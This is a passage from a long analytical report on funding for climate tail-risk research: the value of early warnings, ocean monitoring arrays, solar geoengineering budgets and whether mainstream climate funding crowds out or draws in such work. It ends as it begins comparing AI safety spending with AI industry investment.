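If returns are logarithmic, the total value of work on a problem is I × ln(S), where I is a constant for the problem's importance and S is current spending. One more dollar is then worth I / S.

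Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why research might behave like this. Suppose a field contains ten questions that cost about $1 million each to answer, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and the hard questions are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten answers, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, so each roughly tenfold increase in spending buys the same benefit.

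Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern when researchers don't know which questions are easy and work on everything at once, although returns may then fall more slowly. In one of his simple models, doubling the resources divided the value of the next unit by 1.4 instead of 2. In a companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), he finds support for the pattern in several sources, including data on drug approvals and the history of research.

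His argument holds only if a field has many different one-off problems, none far more important than the rest. He warns that it can fail when the field is just beginning or near its end.

No single formula covers both climate finance and research on tail risks. Climate finance is about 27,000 times the $75 million a year that goes to solar geoengineering and ARIA's tipping-point programme. By the formula, an extra dollar for those two would do 27 times as much good as an extra dollar of climate finance, even if they were only a thousandth as important. But most climate finance buys equipment, and solar farms are nearly copies of one another. A new one displaces about as much coal as the one before, and building many of them has made the next ones cheaper. A wind farm also cuts emissions simply by running, while a study reduces harm only if somebody acts on it.

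The comparison is safer between similar kinds of research, such as studies of permafrost and of Greenland's ice, but the reason one budget is smaller still matters. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if other funders share your values, know the field and choose sensibly, they would already have paid for the best work, so a small budget is weak evidence that extra money would have a large impact.

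### What a warning is worth

Much tail work produces information, which has practical value when it changes a decision. In an invented example, an ocean current has a 5 percent chance of tipping, which would cost $10 trillion. Preparing would cost $200 billion and avert a fifth of that loss, or $2 trillion.

Without more information, the expected benefit of preparing is 5 percent of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. That is less than the cost, so a government that goes by expected values should not prepare. A perfect warning would let it prepare only when tipping was coming, for a net gain of $1.8 trillion. Since tipping happens in 5 percent of cases, the warning is worth $90 billion.

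Real warnings are sometimes wrong. Suppose a warning system detects half of the cases where tipping is coming and also gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the cases where it isn't. The government then prepares correctly 2.5 percent of the time, for an expected gain of $45 billion, and needlessly 4.75 percent of the time, at an expected cost of $9.5 billion. The system is worth the difference, about $35 billion.

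| Warning | Alarm when tipping is coming | Alarm when it isn't | Chance of tipping after an alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | $90 billion |
| Imperfect | 50% | 5% | 34% | about $35 billion |
| Noisy | 50% | 20% | 12% | $7 billion |
| Useless | 50% | 50% | 5% | nothing |

Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of tipping is above 10 percent. After the last warning, the chance is 5 percent, so the government has no reason to change its plans in response.

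The value of a warning depends as much on the decision as on the science. If tipping would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, preparing would avert only $200 billion in losses, which is what it costs, so even a perfect warning would be worth nothing. If preparing cost only $10 billion, the government should prepare even without a warning, and a perfect one would save it just $9.5 billion in needless preparation. A warning that comes too late to prepare, or that the government ignores, has no value in any of these cases.

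### Published estimates

Economists have made similar calculations with models of the real climate. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) estimates the value of knowing how evenly solar geoengineering would undo the effects of greenhouse gases, since cooling the whole planet by the right amount could still leave some regions worse off. Perfect knowledge in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion, and cutting the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion. Most of the gain comes from less climate damage, not from spending less on emissions cuts.

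They estimate that a large research programme would cost about $2 billion. It would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing the $4.5 trillion result. They acknowledge that their values could be wrong by a factor of three or more, which would barely affect this conclusion.

The assumptions about who acts matter much more. Harding and colleagues model a single planner who governs the whole world for everyone's benefit. Even in the worst of their five cases, solar geoengineering can remove 45 percent of climate damage, and the planner uses it in every case, so research only helps the planner decide how much to use. The model mostly leaves out the risks of a reckless government or a conflict over how much to cool the planet. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that, with several governments, better knowledge could make things worse by encouraging one of them to act alone.

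There are comparable estimates for ordinary climate science. In a study summarised in Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015), Chris Hope estimated the value of halving the range of uncertainty about the climate's short-term response to carbon dioxide. It would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could use the result to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030. Hope says the world gets this value only if it changes its emissions in response.

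Better instruments can also allow earlier decisions. Cooke et al. (2015) studied CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission accurate enough to establish the rate of warming from a shorter record. They assume that finding fast warming would trigger a stricter climate policy. *Economic Value of an Advanced Climate Observing System* treats such a purchase as worthwhile if the extra damage it averts exceeds its cost, with both discounted to the present.

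*Early detection of changes in the North Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Keller, Deutsch and colleagues, 2007) found that a confident, early prediction of a threshold in these Atlantic currents, known as the AMOC, could be worth far more than a typical observing system costs. But ship surveys about once a decade could easily miss the change, and finding a practical system to make such a prediction remained an open problem. The harm is also hard to price. The University of Hamburg's *Weaker ocean circulation could cost trillions* notes that until recently economists thought a weaker AMOC would be beneficial because it would cool the Northern Hemisphere.

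All these figures estimate the value of knowing something, not the value of a grant to study it. They make a strong case for attempting the research, since it costs so little in comparison. They are much less useful for choosing between projects, because that choice depends on how likely each project is to succeed and how likely someone is to use the result. Wielicki, a NASA scientist, puts US federal spending on climate science at about $2 billion a year, unchanged for 25 years when adjusted for inflation, and says economists have paid little attention to how much it should be.

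### ARIA's second phase

ARIA has run into the problem of who will use a warning. It set out plans for the second phase of its tipping-point programme in ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026). The first phase paid for better instruments, models and methods. The second is supposed to join them into a working early warning system for the subpolar gyre south of Greenland. The system has six modules:

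1. A lasting network of ocean instruments that can shift its attention to where data are most needed.
2. Measurements of fresh water flowing from Greenland's ice sheet into the North Atlantic.
3. A continuously updated estimate of the state of the ocean.
4. Detection of warning signs that have a physical explanation.
5. Forecasts of ocean change from a few years to decades ahead.
6. Translation of the forecasts into likely impacts and sensible responses.

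Dividing the work into modules lets ARIA replace a weak one without redesigning the rest. A dedicated team will connect the modules. ARIA wants forecasts a few years ahead partly because researchers can check them, unlike projections for the end of the century.

The sixth module came out of conversations with people in government, finance, fisheries and climate security. ARIA concluded that a warning has little value if its users don't trust the evidence, don't understand the consequences or don't know what to do. Besides asking when the gyre might tip and what would follow, ARIA now asks which decisions depend on the answer and how long people have to make them. It plans to test a first version of the whole system in late 2027 against a real user's decision.

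Some potential users are already interested. Iceland treats a possible AMOC collapse as a threat to national security, and Finland has paid for research on what a weaker AMOC would do to the country. But an interested government may not have a plan for responding to a warning. In November 2026, ARIA was still advertising for someone to lead the search for users. It also set aside money for studies comparing the cost of a warning system with the harm from tipping.

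On the invented figures above, a programme with ARIA's budget of about $155 million would be worth funding if it had a 1 in 230 chance of producing the imperfect warning. The required chance is low, but the calculation assumes that a government is ready to spend $200 billion when the alarm goes off and that somebody knows the false alarm rate. Forecasters learn how often they are wrong about storms because storms are common, but the AMOC has never collapsed while instruments were recording it.

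RAPID, a line of instruments across the Atlantic at 26.5° north, came close to raising a false alarm in 2009 and 2010, when it recorded a sharp drop in the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) that looked like the early stages of a collapse. Researchers later traced the drop partly to unusual winds. *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure* (Gunnarsson, Chafik and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of what scientists can learn from long records, in this case that wind alone can cause dips of that size.

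ARIA expects the instruments and forecasts to be useful for other decisions about the North Atlantic even if a reliable warning proves impossible. That makes the money less likely to be wasted, but better fisheries forecasts would not justify the budget as tail work.

### Keeping the ocean arrays running

Smaller sums may do more for the existing ocean arrays. Gunnarsson and colleagues wrote their report for Nordic ministers with help from scientists whose institutes run some of the instruments and so have an interest in more funding. Their figures are still useful because they show what particular amounts would pay for.

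| Item | Cost a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch moorings in OSNAP | about €1.2 million | One country's part of a line of instruments across the northern Atlantic |
| All of OSNAP | €7–8 million | The whole line, with the US, UK, Germany and Canada |
| Filling the gap if the US withdrew | €7–10 million | The American share of the main AMOC arrays |
| Argo at present | about $40 million | About 3,600 drifting floats worldwide |
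| Argo as planned for 2030 | about $100 million | 4,700 floats, including about 1,200 that dive below 4,000 metres |

Logarithmic returns clearly fail for OSNAP. It measures the flow across the whole ocean, and losing the American, British or Dutch part would end that measurement, even though the Dutch part costs only about a sixth of the total. The first euro cut from a full budget could therefore do much more harm than an extra euro could do good.

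RAPID is also worth continuing because its record becomes more useful as it gets longer. Gunnarsson and colleagues cite estimates that one array needs 25 to 40 years of data to separate a lasting trend from natural swings. RAPID started in 2004, so it will reach 25 years in 2029. If it stopped in 2027, a replacement started a few years later would not reach 25 years until the 2050s. A recent study may have shortened the wait to about 20 years by combining several arrays, but only because all of them had kept running. The latest RAPID data show that the currents are still weakening (National Oceanography Centre, *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend*, 2026).

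The records also help scientists judge climate models. In one study that Gunnarsson and colleagues describe, unadjusted models projected that the AMOC would slow by 32 percent by 2100, plus or minus 37 points. Adjusting the models using observations changed the estimate to 51 percent, plus or minus 8 points. If other researchers confirm this result, the data will have narrowed the range almost fivefold and raised the projected slowdown.

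The arrays are short of money because most of them depend on research grants of two to five years. These grants reward new ideas, which looks like a bad way to fund monitoring, since a good monitoring programme does the same thing every year for decades. One scientist has kept the Dutch moorings going for twelve years by winning five grants in a row, against proposals from fields such as astronomy and mathematics. A single rejection could end the work. Every cross-ocean array also needs Argo's floats for its calculations, and their number has fallen from about 3,900 to 3,600. Mulkey (2026) reports in *Outrage rescued an important ocean research program. Crucial ones remain at risk* that senators saved one American ocean network but other programmes were running out of funding.

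More money would not fix everything. Crews have to recover many of the instruments by ship, so data from the main arrays arrive about two years late. That delay is acceptable for detecting a trend over decades but a drawback for early warning. The British team behind RAPID is testing a way to send data from important moorings every six months.

### Budgets for solar geoengineering research

The best-known recommendation for solar geoengineering research comes from the US National Academies, which advise the American government. Their 2021 report, *Reflecting Sunlight*, proposed that the United States spend $100–200 million over five years. SRM360 found $214 million in solar geoengineering funding worldwide from 2021 through 2025, or about $139 million without Stardust, and not all of that paid for research.

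Worldwide spending has therefore roughly reached the level the Academies proposed for the United States alone. This makes their figure weaker evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that the United States carried out the public programme they proposed. Money for a company's own particle is a poor substitute for open research on rainfall or ozone.

Harding and colleagues' estimate of $2 billion is at least ten times the Academies' figure. It is a sum of discounted future costs, based on the Academies' report and the judgment of climate experts in the United States and China. Raising $2 billion would take about 45 years at the recent average of $44 million a year from all funders.

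| Plan or record | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academies' proposal, United States only | $100–200 million | Five years |
| Harding and colleagues' large-scale programme | about $2 billion | Future years, discounted |
| All funding SRM360 found, worldwide | $214 million | 2021–2025 |
| Research funding SRM360 found, worldwide | about $136 million | 2007–2025 |
| Further public commitments SRM360 found, worldwide | $154 million | From 2026 |

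The field now receives about eleven times its average annual funding from 2007 to 2020. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar now buys about an eleventh of what it bought then. Some of the questions that were cheap to answer have already been answered. The best example in Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) is GeoMIP, a joint project of climate modelling groups that began in 2011 and has produced 170 papers. Its models show that reflecting sunlight could hold the global temperature steady while carbon dioxide rises, but that average rainfall would fall. Another general simulation would probably add little. Work on particular regions, or on plants and animals, could add more, since Poulin says researchers have barely studied the effects on living things.

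### People, instruments and permission

A field can also receive money faster than it can use it. If only a few people know how to run deep-sea moorings, doubling the grants next year would mostly make funders compete for the same people. Over ten years, the money can train new ones. ARIA's *A coordinated, international effort to develop an early warning system* (2025) reports that the agency's first 26 teams included people who had moved from optics, computer science and nuclear physics. Skilled newcomers will therefore come when someone pays them. But a successor on the Dutch moorings would need some assurance that the job will exist after the next grant.

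Instruments take time too. Standard Argo floats go down only about 2,000 metres, and much of the AMOC's return flow is deeper. Floats that can reach it are still in a pilot phase. Ships are expensive and becoming more expensive, but Gunnarsson and colleagues think Nordic countries could lend theirs within months. For the arrays at risk before 2028, borrowing ships may be quicker than designing a new fund.

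Permission is often the scarcest resource for outdoor work on solar geoengineering. A larger equipment budget would not have helped teams at Harvard or the University of Washington. Harvard's balloon experiment had money but never flew. In 2024 the Washington team fitted out a retired aircraft carrier to spray salt particles over the sea off Alameda, California, to test cloud brightening. The city council learned of the project from The New York Times and voted unanimously to stop it, and the university has announced no plans to resume outdoor work.

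Permission is easier to get for some projects than for others. In Australia, researchers have tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2016, mostly with government money. They are trying to protect a reef that Australians value, and any cooling would happen there. ARIA has made an effort to get permission even for its tipping-point programme, which only takes measurements. It set up a mostly Greenlandic committee to oversee research in Greenland, and the programme employs a historian from Greenland to liaise with local people.

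## Whether mainstream climate funding crowds out tail research or draws it in

The Atlantic arrays need data from Argo's floats for their calculations, and ARIA's tipping-point programme hires people whom other funders trained. A good deal of tail research therefore depends on money spent for other reasons. The same spending could also hold tail research back if it diverts grants, people or attention that would otherwise go to studying the worst outcomes.

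Most of the two trillion dollars of climate finance is lending and investment, which doesn't compete with ocean moorings for money. Public research budgets and climate philanthropy are far smaller, but within them one topic can take money from another. These two kinds of funding don't move together. Climate Policy Initiative's preliminary figure for climate finance rose slightly in 2025, the year the US government began cutting climate science.

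### Eight ways one budget can affect another

| Mechanism | Effect on tail work | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed research budgets | Crowds out | A science agency has a set sum, so a grant for one topic leaves less for the others |
| Calls tied to policy targets | Crowds out | Funders ask for studies of 1.5 or 2 °C, and researchers apply for the money available |
| Scarce specialists | Crowds out | Well-funded topics hire the few people who could do tail work |
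| Avoided topics | Crowds out | Scientists and donors keep away from subjects that might distract from cutting emissions |
| Shared equipment | Draws in | Tail researchers use satellites, ships and climate models that others paid for |
| Trained scientists | Draws in | Ordinary climate grants train people who later take up tail questions |
| Donors | Draws in | Foundations and investors start with clean energy and later fund riskier work |
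| Public concern | Draws in | Worry about the climate raises climate spending of every kind |

Several of these can operate at once, and the balance may differ between, say, ocean moorings and solar geoengineering.

The clearest case of competition within a fixed budget comes from American oceanography. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, scaled back the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a large network of ocean instruments. Jaime Palter, an oceanographer at the University of Rhode Island, told Grist that the savings went to other ocean science, which fits the crowding-out argument. But the network isn't purely mainstream, since scientists also use its data to study the AMOC, according to Eos. The episode therefore shows that ocean projects compete with each other for money, but not that mainstream projects crowd out tail research.

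### Where the research money went

*The misallocation of climate research funding* provides the broadest evidence on how funders divide climate research money, using data on 4.3 million grants worth $1.3 trillion. Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool searched the grants' titles and abstracts for obvious phrases such as "global warming" and for a longer list of subtler terms. Social Science Space's *A 10th of Climate Change Research Funding Goes to Social Science* (2020) explains that the grants came from funders in 37 countries, including China, India and Russia, but that the data cover only money awarded by competition. The data exclude the core funding that governments give directly to institutes, which is common in China, France and Germany, and probably miss most of the cost of satellites.

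Between 1990 and 2018, less than 4.59 percent of the money went to climate research, according to *Key climate research severely underfunded*, published by NUPI, the Norwegian institute where Overland works. Lab Manager's *Climate Change Research Funding* reports $40 billion for the natural and technical sciences and $4.6 billion for the social sciences and humanities, or about $1.4 billion and $160 million a year over the 29 years.

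If climate research receives 4.59 percent of competitive research money, a rejected proposal on tail risks may well have lost to one in medicine or physics. The scientist who maintains the Dutch moorings in the Atlantic, for example, had to win grants in competition with astronomers and mathematicians. When all fields compete for the same grants, cutting mainstream climate research would free very little money for research on tail risks.

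The funding split between disciplines suggests that social and historical research on tail risks is likely to struggle most. Tipping-point research is mostly physics, chemistry and biology, which are well funded. The research on societal fragility that Kemp and colleagues want falls largely outside the natural sciences, where $160 million a year had to cover every social and historical question about the climate. Tail-risk researchers in different disciplines, such as oceanographers and historians of famine, also apply to very different funders.

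Overland and Sovacool think funders assume that politicians and citizens will change their behaviour once natural scientists have worked out the causes and remedies. If they are right, a mainstream belief is keeping money away from the social sciences. A simpler explanation is that research ships cost more than interviews. Another is that funders may have noticed weaknesses in the social science. Overland and Sovacool criticise some of it for a lack of rigour, and mention an assessment that found 96 theories relevant to the narrow question of whether people accept new technologies. We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right, because the budget would look lopsided whether one field pushed the other out or the other never had much money to begin with.

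### How hard it is to change a scientist's subject

Mainstream grants can draw specialists away from tail research only if scientists are willing to change subjects for money. The best evidence on this is from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, examined which scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health invited applications on topics it had chosen, how close those topics were to the scientists' earlier work, and how much money was available. According to the American Economic Association's summary, scientists were much more likely to respond when the topic was close to what they already did.

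The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a change of that size small. The figures imply a starting point of roughly $330,000 a year. The published version drops the estimate from its abstract but still finds that the costs of switching are large. It adds that funding chosen topics may be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

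If climate scientists are like medical researchers, neither mainstream nor tail funders can easily persuade established scientists to change subjects. At the cost Myers estimated, ARIA's roughly $31 million a year for tipping points would get about 30 scientists to shift their research slightly. The comparison is crude, because an oceanographer may find it easier to change subjects than a cancer biologist, and ARIA has attracted people from quite different fields.

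Some changes of research topic take very little effort, though, such as running the same model for a 1.5 °C world instead of a 4 °C world. Funding calls tied to the Paris targets could therefore have shifted modelling away from high warming, which fits the drift towards 1.5 °C that Jehn's team found in IPCC reports. The same calls are less likely to have drawn researchers away from work on deep-sea moorings.

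Drawing students into tail research also costs less than drawing in professors, because students haven't chosen a subject yet. Mainstream programmes can add to the supply of tail researchers by training them. The University of Chicago is also adding permanent posts, and SRM360 reports that its centre for climate interventions, which formally opened in 2026, has the university president's backing for ten faculty. The NSF, however, has ended its fellowships for recent doctoral graduates in Earth science, according to Eos.

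Mainstream grants can also keep a tail researcher's laboratory running between tail grants. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. Over the two years around a delay, the laboratories cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month, and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was to pay, and laboratories with other grants cut pay by less. A team that measures ocean currents on a tail grant of two to five years could likewise use a mainstream climate grant to keep technicians it would otherwise lose before the next tail grant arrives.

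### The old reluctance to discuss adaptation

The fear that work on solar geoengineering weakens mitigation can itself harm tail research, if it keeps people from studying the subject. The best precedent is adaptation, which many people in the 1990s were reluctant to discuss for the same reason.

That reluctance faded, and adaptation funding grew. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), by the American environmental group NRDC, reports that rich countries' adaptation finance for poorer ones grew from around $20 billion in 2019 to $34.7 billion in 2024. Development banks raised their own adaptation finance for low- and middle-income countries by 31 percent in 2025, to $35 billion. The same banks and UN funds that pay for mitigation channelled much of this money, so mainstream climate finance eventually supported adaptation.

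Adaptation still received only about 3 percent of climate finance in 2024. Most climate finance is loans and investments, which favor projects that earn an income, such as solar farms, over those that don't, such as sea walls. This probably explains more of the gap than the old taboo does.

Adaptation also had the advantage that governments promised to double its funding, which none has done for tail work such as ocean monitoring or famine planning. They made that promise at the UN climate talks in Glasgow in 2021, and they now aim to triple adaptation finance by 2035. India and others can point to these promises when they complain that nearly all the money goes to mitigation.

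Talati (2025) traces solar geoengineering's rise in prominence to a 2006 paper by Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone. A mainstream scientist thus did a lot to make the subject respectable, but respectability didn't guarantee money. According to SRM360's *SRM Funding Overview*, government funding surged in 2012 and had fallen to almost nothing by 2017.

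### Who paid for the growth of solar geoengineering

Funding for solar geoengineering grew about elevenfold, from $19.1 million in 2011–2015 to $214 million in 2021–2025, according to SRM360. After inflation, the increase was a little over eightfold. Excluding Stardust, a for-profit company, it was about sevenfold before inflation.

The early figure is uncertain. The 2025 edition of the same count put funding at $34.9 million for 2010–2014 and $112.1 million for 2020–2024, only a threefold rise. The two editions cover different years, and Stardust raised $60 million in 2025, but neither fact explains why the early baseline fell so much. SRM360 also lowered its figure for total US government spending and commitments from $39.0 million to $26.5 million, which may explain part of the drop. The newer edition is probably better, but a growth rate calculated from such a small starting figure is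 weak evidence.

If mainstream climate work draws in donors, the people who paid for this growth should have come from it. They did, in part.

| Funder | Spent and committed | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | $75.0 million | Awz Ventures, which has ties to defence agencies, put in the first $15 million; a climate investor led the other $60 million |
| UK government | $64.2 million | Mostly ARIA, which funds ambitious research of many kinds, and the Natural Environment Research Council |
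| Quadrature Climate Foundation | $50.0 million | A British foundation set up to fund climate work |
| Simons Foundation | $50.0 million | An American foundation that mainly funds mathematics and basic science |
| Australian government | $22.6 million | Includes a programme to protect the Great Barrier Reef |

The climate investor was Lowercarbon Capital, which *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* describes as one of the most respected climate technology investors. Counting that whole round as climate money, along with Quadrature's and Australia's, gives about $133 million of the $262 million in the table. This is a generous count, because other investors joined Lowercarbon and some of Australia's money may have come from outside the reef programme. Simons and Awz, which came from outside climate work, supplied $65 million. The British government's money is hard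 to classify because ARIA is not a climate agency, though its cooling programme exists because of climate change.

So perhaps half of the money from these funders came through mainstream climate work. This supports the donor mechanism but doesn't measure it. Quadrature might not otherwise have given its $50 million to anything, or the money might have replaced grants for clean energy or ocean monitoring. If it replaced grants for ocean monitoring, one kind of tail work would have crowded out another.

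Concern about tipping points can also raise money for another part of the tail, solar geoengineering. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that opposes the technology, reports that tipping points are becoming a more important motive for research on spraying particles into the stratosphere. It says funding for solar geoengineering nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, and attributes the vast majority of the increase to public money. Its list of new awards shows a smaller public share. British and Swiss public funders account for about €76 million, and Stardust, a private company, for €50 million. The report also seems to count each award in full in the year it was made, so a large multi-year grant looks like a sudden jump in funding.

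### Whether public money pushes out private money

In the older SRM360 record, donors seem to have first increased their funding for solar geoengineering as governments withdrew theirs. Philanthropic funding stayed below $5 million a year until 2016, then rose to between $5 million and $10 million just as government money disappeared. This timing fits SRM360's claim that donors often step in where governments find spending hard to justify. The opposite may also happen, because a government that starts funding a subject may give donors a reason to leave it.

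There is no sign that donors pulled back when government funding returned, which suggests they were not only filling a gap. Government funding recovered to about $9.5 million a year in the early 2020s, and philanthropic funding passed $20 million in 2024. For 2026 onwards, donors have committed $101 million and governments about $52 million. Donors might have given even more without ARIA.

Public grants can also help people who never receive them. Slides from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, discuss a 2022 study by Myers and Lanahan of US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The grants are worth $150,000 to $1 million each, and many are for inventions the department has asked for. Tracing the benefits to other inventors only through citations would miss about half of those benefits. This finding is about how ideas spread, so it leaves open whether the firms or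 their investors spent less of their own money. But it does suggest that the citations in tail research would understate mainstream influence on it.

### The American cuts as a test

If mainstream climate research crowds out research on tail risks, tail research should gain when the mainstream shrinks. US science cuts since January 2025 provide a rough test. *Q&A* (Dunne, 2026) reports that the Trump administration froze or ended 7,800 research grants across all sciences, nearly 2,000 of them from the NSF, and laid off 25,000 scientists and other staff. Courts later ordered the government to restore thousands of grants, but it was unclear in February 2026 whether the money had arrived.

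The 2026 budget request proposed no funding for climate research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Eos reported, but Congress has repeatedly protected science programmes from such requests. Agencies can still spend less than Congress sets. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Administration Pushes Ahead With NOAA Climate And Weather Cuts*, NOAA's research arm planned to spend nearly $100 million less in 2025 than Congress had set, a 14 percent cut that fell especially on climate. By June 2026, National Science Foundation funding for the geosciences, including oceanography, was down by more than half from a year earlier, according to Grist.

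#### Atlantic monitoring

The instruments that measure the AMOC are still in the water, but nothing suggests they gained from the cuts. US funding for the two main arrays, OSNAP and RAPID, is due to run out after 2027. Susan Lozier, who co-leads OSNAP, told Grist that her team had asked the NSF for further funding more than a year earlier and had heard nothing definite.

Argo is in a similar position. The United States has deployed about half of the floats, and their batteries last about five years. NOAA's budget for them has stayed flat, so new floats go in too slowly to replace the old ones. The part of the network that measures oxygen and acidity ran out of NSF money in 2025 and was due to deploy its last floats in autumn 2026.

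The Ocean Observatories Initiative came closest to disappearing. In May 2026 the NSF announced that it would remove most of this $368 million network, including an array in the Irminger Sea, south of Greenland. Senators from both parties objected. On 18 June, the agency said in its *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* that it would stop the removals and planned to put back an array it had already taken out of the Pacific.

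The network was saved because it was useful to people with no special interest in tipping points. Jeff Merkley, one of the senators, spoke of fishermen and coastal communities who need the data, and the NSF cited the concerns of those who rely on it. An array that mostly serves researchers studying the AMOC has fewer such supporters. Sharing equipment with mainstream work may therefore protect tail-risk research politically, as well as making it cheaper.

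#### Polar research

The damage to Antarctic research is easier to see. In October 2025, citing the budget, the NSF ended its lease more than three years early on the *Nathaniel B. Palmer*, the only American icebreaker dedicated to Antarctic research. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* (2026) says the following season was the first in nearly 60 years without a dedicated American research ship there.

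This matters for Thwaites, a glacier in West Antarctica that holds back neighbouring ice. If Thwaites and the ice behind it melted completely, the sea could rise by about 10 feet. Satellites can measure how fast the glacier is shrinking, but scientists have to be on the ice to answer some questions, and the nearest research station is more than 1,000 miles away. They usually arrive by icebreaker and then helicopter. The *Palmer* supported expeditions to Thwaites in 2019, 2020 and 2022.

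The NSF moved some researchers to two other ships, neither of which can break ice as the *Palmer* could. The Congressional Research Service lists the Coast Guard icebreaker *Healy* as another possibility. Scientific American's *U.S. Cuts Antarctica's Only Research Icebreaker Ship under Trump Budget Squeeze* says the round trip from the Arctic alone would take 60 days. The NSF has asked for $900 million towards a new ship, but doesn't expect the ship until 2032.

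Research projects can depend heavily on infrastructure that others pay for. Jessie Creamean, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, had funding for an 18-month study at an American station in Antarctica and was due to travel on the *Palmer*. When the NSF gave up the ship, she had to cancel, although her grant was intact. In February 2026 her equipment was still sitting in a Chilean port.

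Other losses were smaller. Staff at the US centre that tracks sea ice stopped publishing their monthly summaries, and instruments that had for years measured the energy reaching and leaving the Greenland ice sheet were removed. But American polar science has continued. The NSF awarded a 20-year contract, worth up to $8 billion and due to start in June 2026, to support its Antarctic operations. It presented the contract as a commitment to both science and the country's strategic presence. Researchers also kept up some Alaskan measurements that began in the 1960s and 1970s.

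#### What the cuts can test

Solar geoengineering didn't gain from American public money either. The US government has committed only $397,000 to it from 2026 onwards.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of crowding out, in which tail research expands when mainstream funding falls. They fit the view that the two share ships, floats and staff. But they are a poor test of whether the two compete for money, because the administration cut climate science as a whole and did not offer the savings to other climate projects. When the total budget shrinks, both can lose funding even if a dollar spent on one is unavailable to the other. The 2018 cut to the Ocean Observatories Initiative was a better test of competition because the savings stayed in ocean science.

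Other countries have filled some of the gaps. In January 2026 scientists on a South Korean icebreaker flew to Thwaites to drill through about 3,000 feet of ice. American researchers told Dunne that China and the Nordic countries could take on a larger role. But ocean scientists in Dialogue Earth's *'We really are going blind'* say budgets are also falling in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Helen Findlay of the Plymouth Marine Laboratory says funding for Britain's long-running ocean records hasn't kept up with inflation.

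Britain is the one place where mainstream funding fell while tail funding clearly rose. In May 2026 the government halved its £1.6 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries. ARIA, which funds research, has raised its tipping-point budget by about 40 percent, but its stated reasons have nothing to do with the cut to international aid. No money seems to have moved from one to the other, so the opposite changes in funding don't prove crowding out.

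### Why growing together proves little

Climate finance and funding for solar geoengineering have both grown in recent years, but that does not show whether one affected the other. Mainstream funding may have drawn in tail research. The two may also have grown independently, since cheap solar panels and electric cars drove much of the growth in climate finance, while a handful of donors drove the growth in geoengineering funding. Hotter years and public concern could have raised both. Crowding out is also possible, because tail funding might have grown faster if mainstream funding had stayed small.

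More years of funding totals won't help much to answer this question, because so few people make the decisions. The four largest funders account for about 57 percent of all the money, spent or committed, that SRM360 has found for solar geoengineering. A different vote by one foundation's trustees would change the trend, possibly for reasons unrelated to climate finance.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar scientists who did and did not get mainstream money. Science agencies usually rank proposals and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Proposals just above and below the cutoff are often about equally good, so luck largely decides which of them get funded. Mainstream money would be drawing tail work in if scientists who narrowly won ordinary climate grants went on to do more work on tipping points than those who narrowly missed out, and crowding it out if they did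 less. Agencies keep these rankings but rarely publish them.

The American cuts could supply a second comparison. Suppose 100 climate scientists lost a mainstream grant in 2025, 100 similar scientists kept theirs, and each group had been publishing 20 papers a year on tipping points. Three years later, the first group publishes 14 a year and the second 24. The first group's output fell by 6, but the second group's rise suggests that the first would have reached 24 with its grants, so losing them reduced its output by about 10 papers a year. If the first group instead published 30 because its members turned to tail questions when their mainstream work ended, the grants had been holding back about 6 papers a year.

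This comparison only works if the two groups were alike. If officials ended grants because of their subject, scientists whose work was already close to tail risks might have lost more of them. The court orders could help, since some scientists will have regained their funding sooner than others for reasons unrelated to their research. Papers also take years to appear, so it is too early to run the comparison on the cuts of 2025 and 2026.

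Evidence is missing on what donors would otherwise have done with the money. Quadrature could say whether its geoengineering grants came out of a fixed climate budget, and the Simons Foundation could say whether it would have spent its $50 million on mathematics. Their answers might be self-serving, but they would be more informative than another year of data showing that total funding rose.

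## How spending on AI risk inside the AI industry compares

People who worry about advanced AI also point out that spending on AI safety is small compared with investment in AI. AI safety is work to prevent AI from causing catastrophic harm, for example by escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2026 four technology companies expect to invest about $730 billion, mostly in AI, while the main grantmakers for AI safety expect to give about $1.8 billion, or 0.25 percent as much. Funding for solar geoengineering and ARIA's tipping-point programme together equals about 0.004 percent of climate finance, so the AI percentage is more than 60 times as large. However, most of the $730 billion goes toward building the technology that people are worried about.

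### What the companies invest

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' forecasts of their capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 in January | Forecast for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
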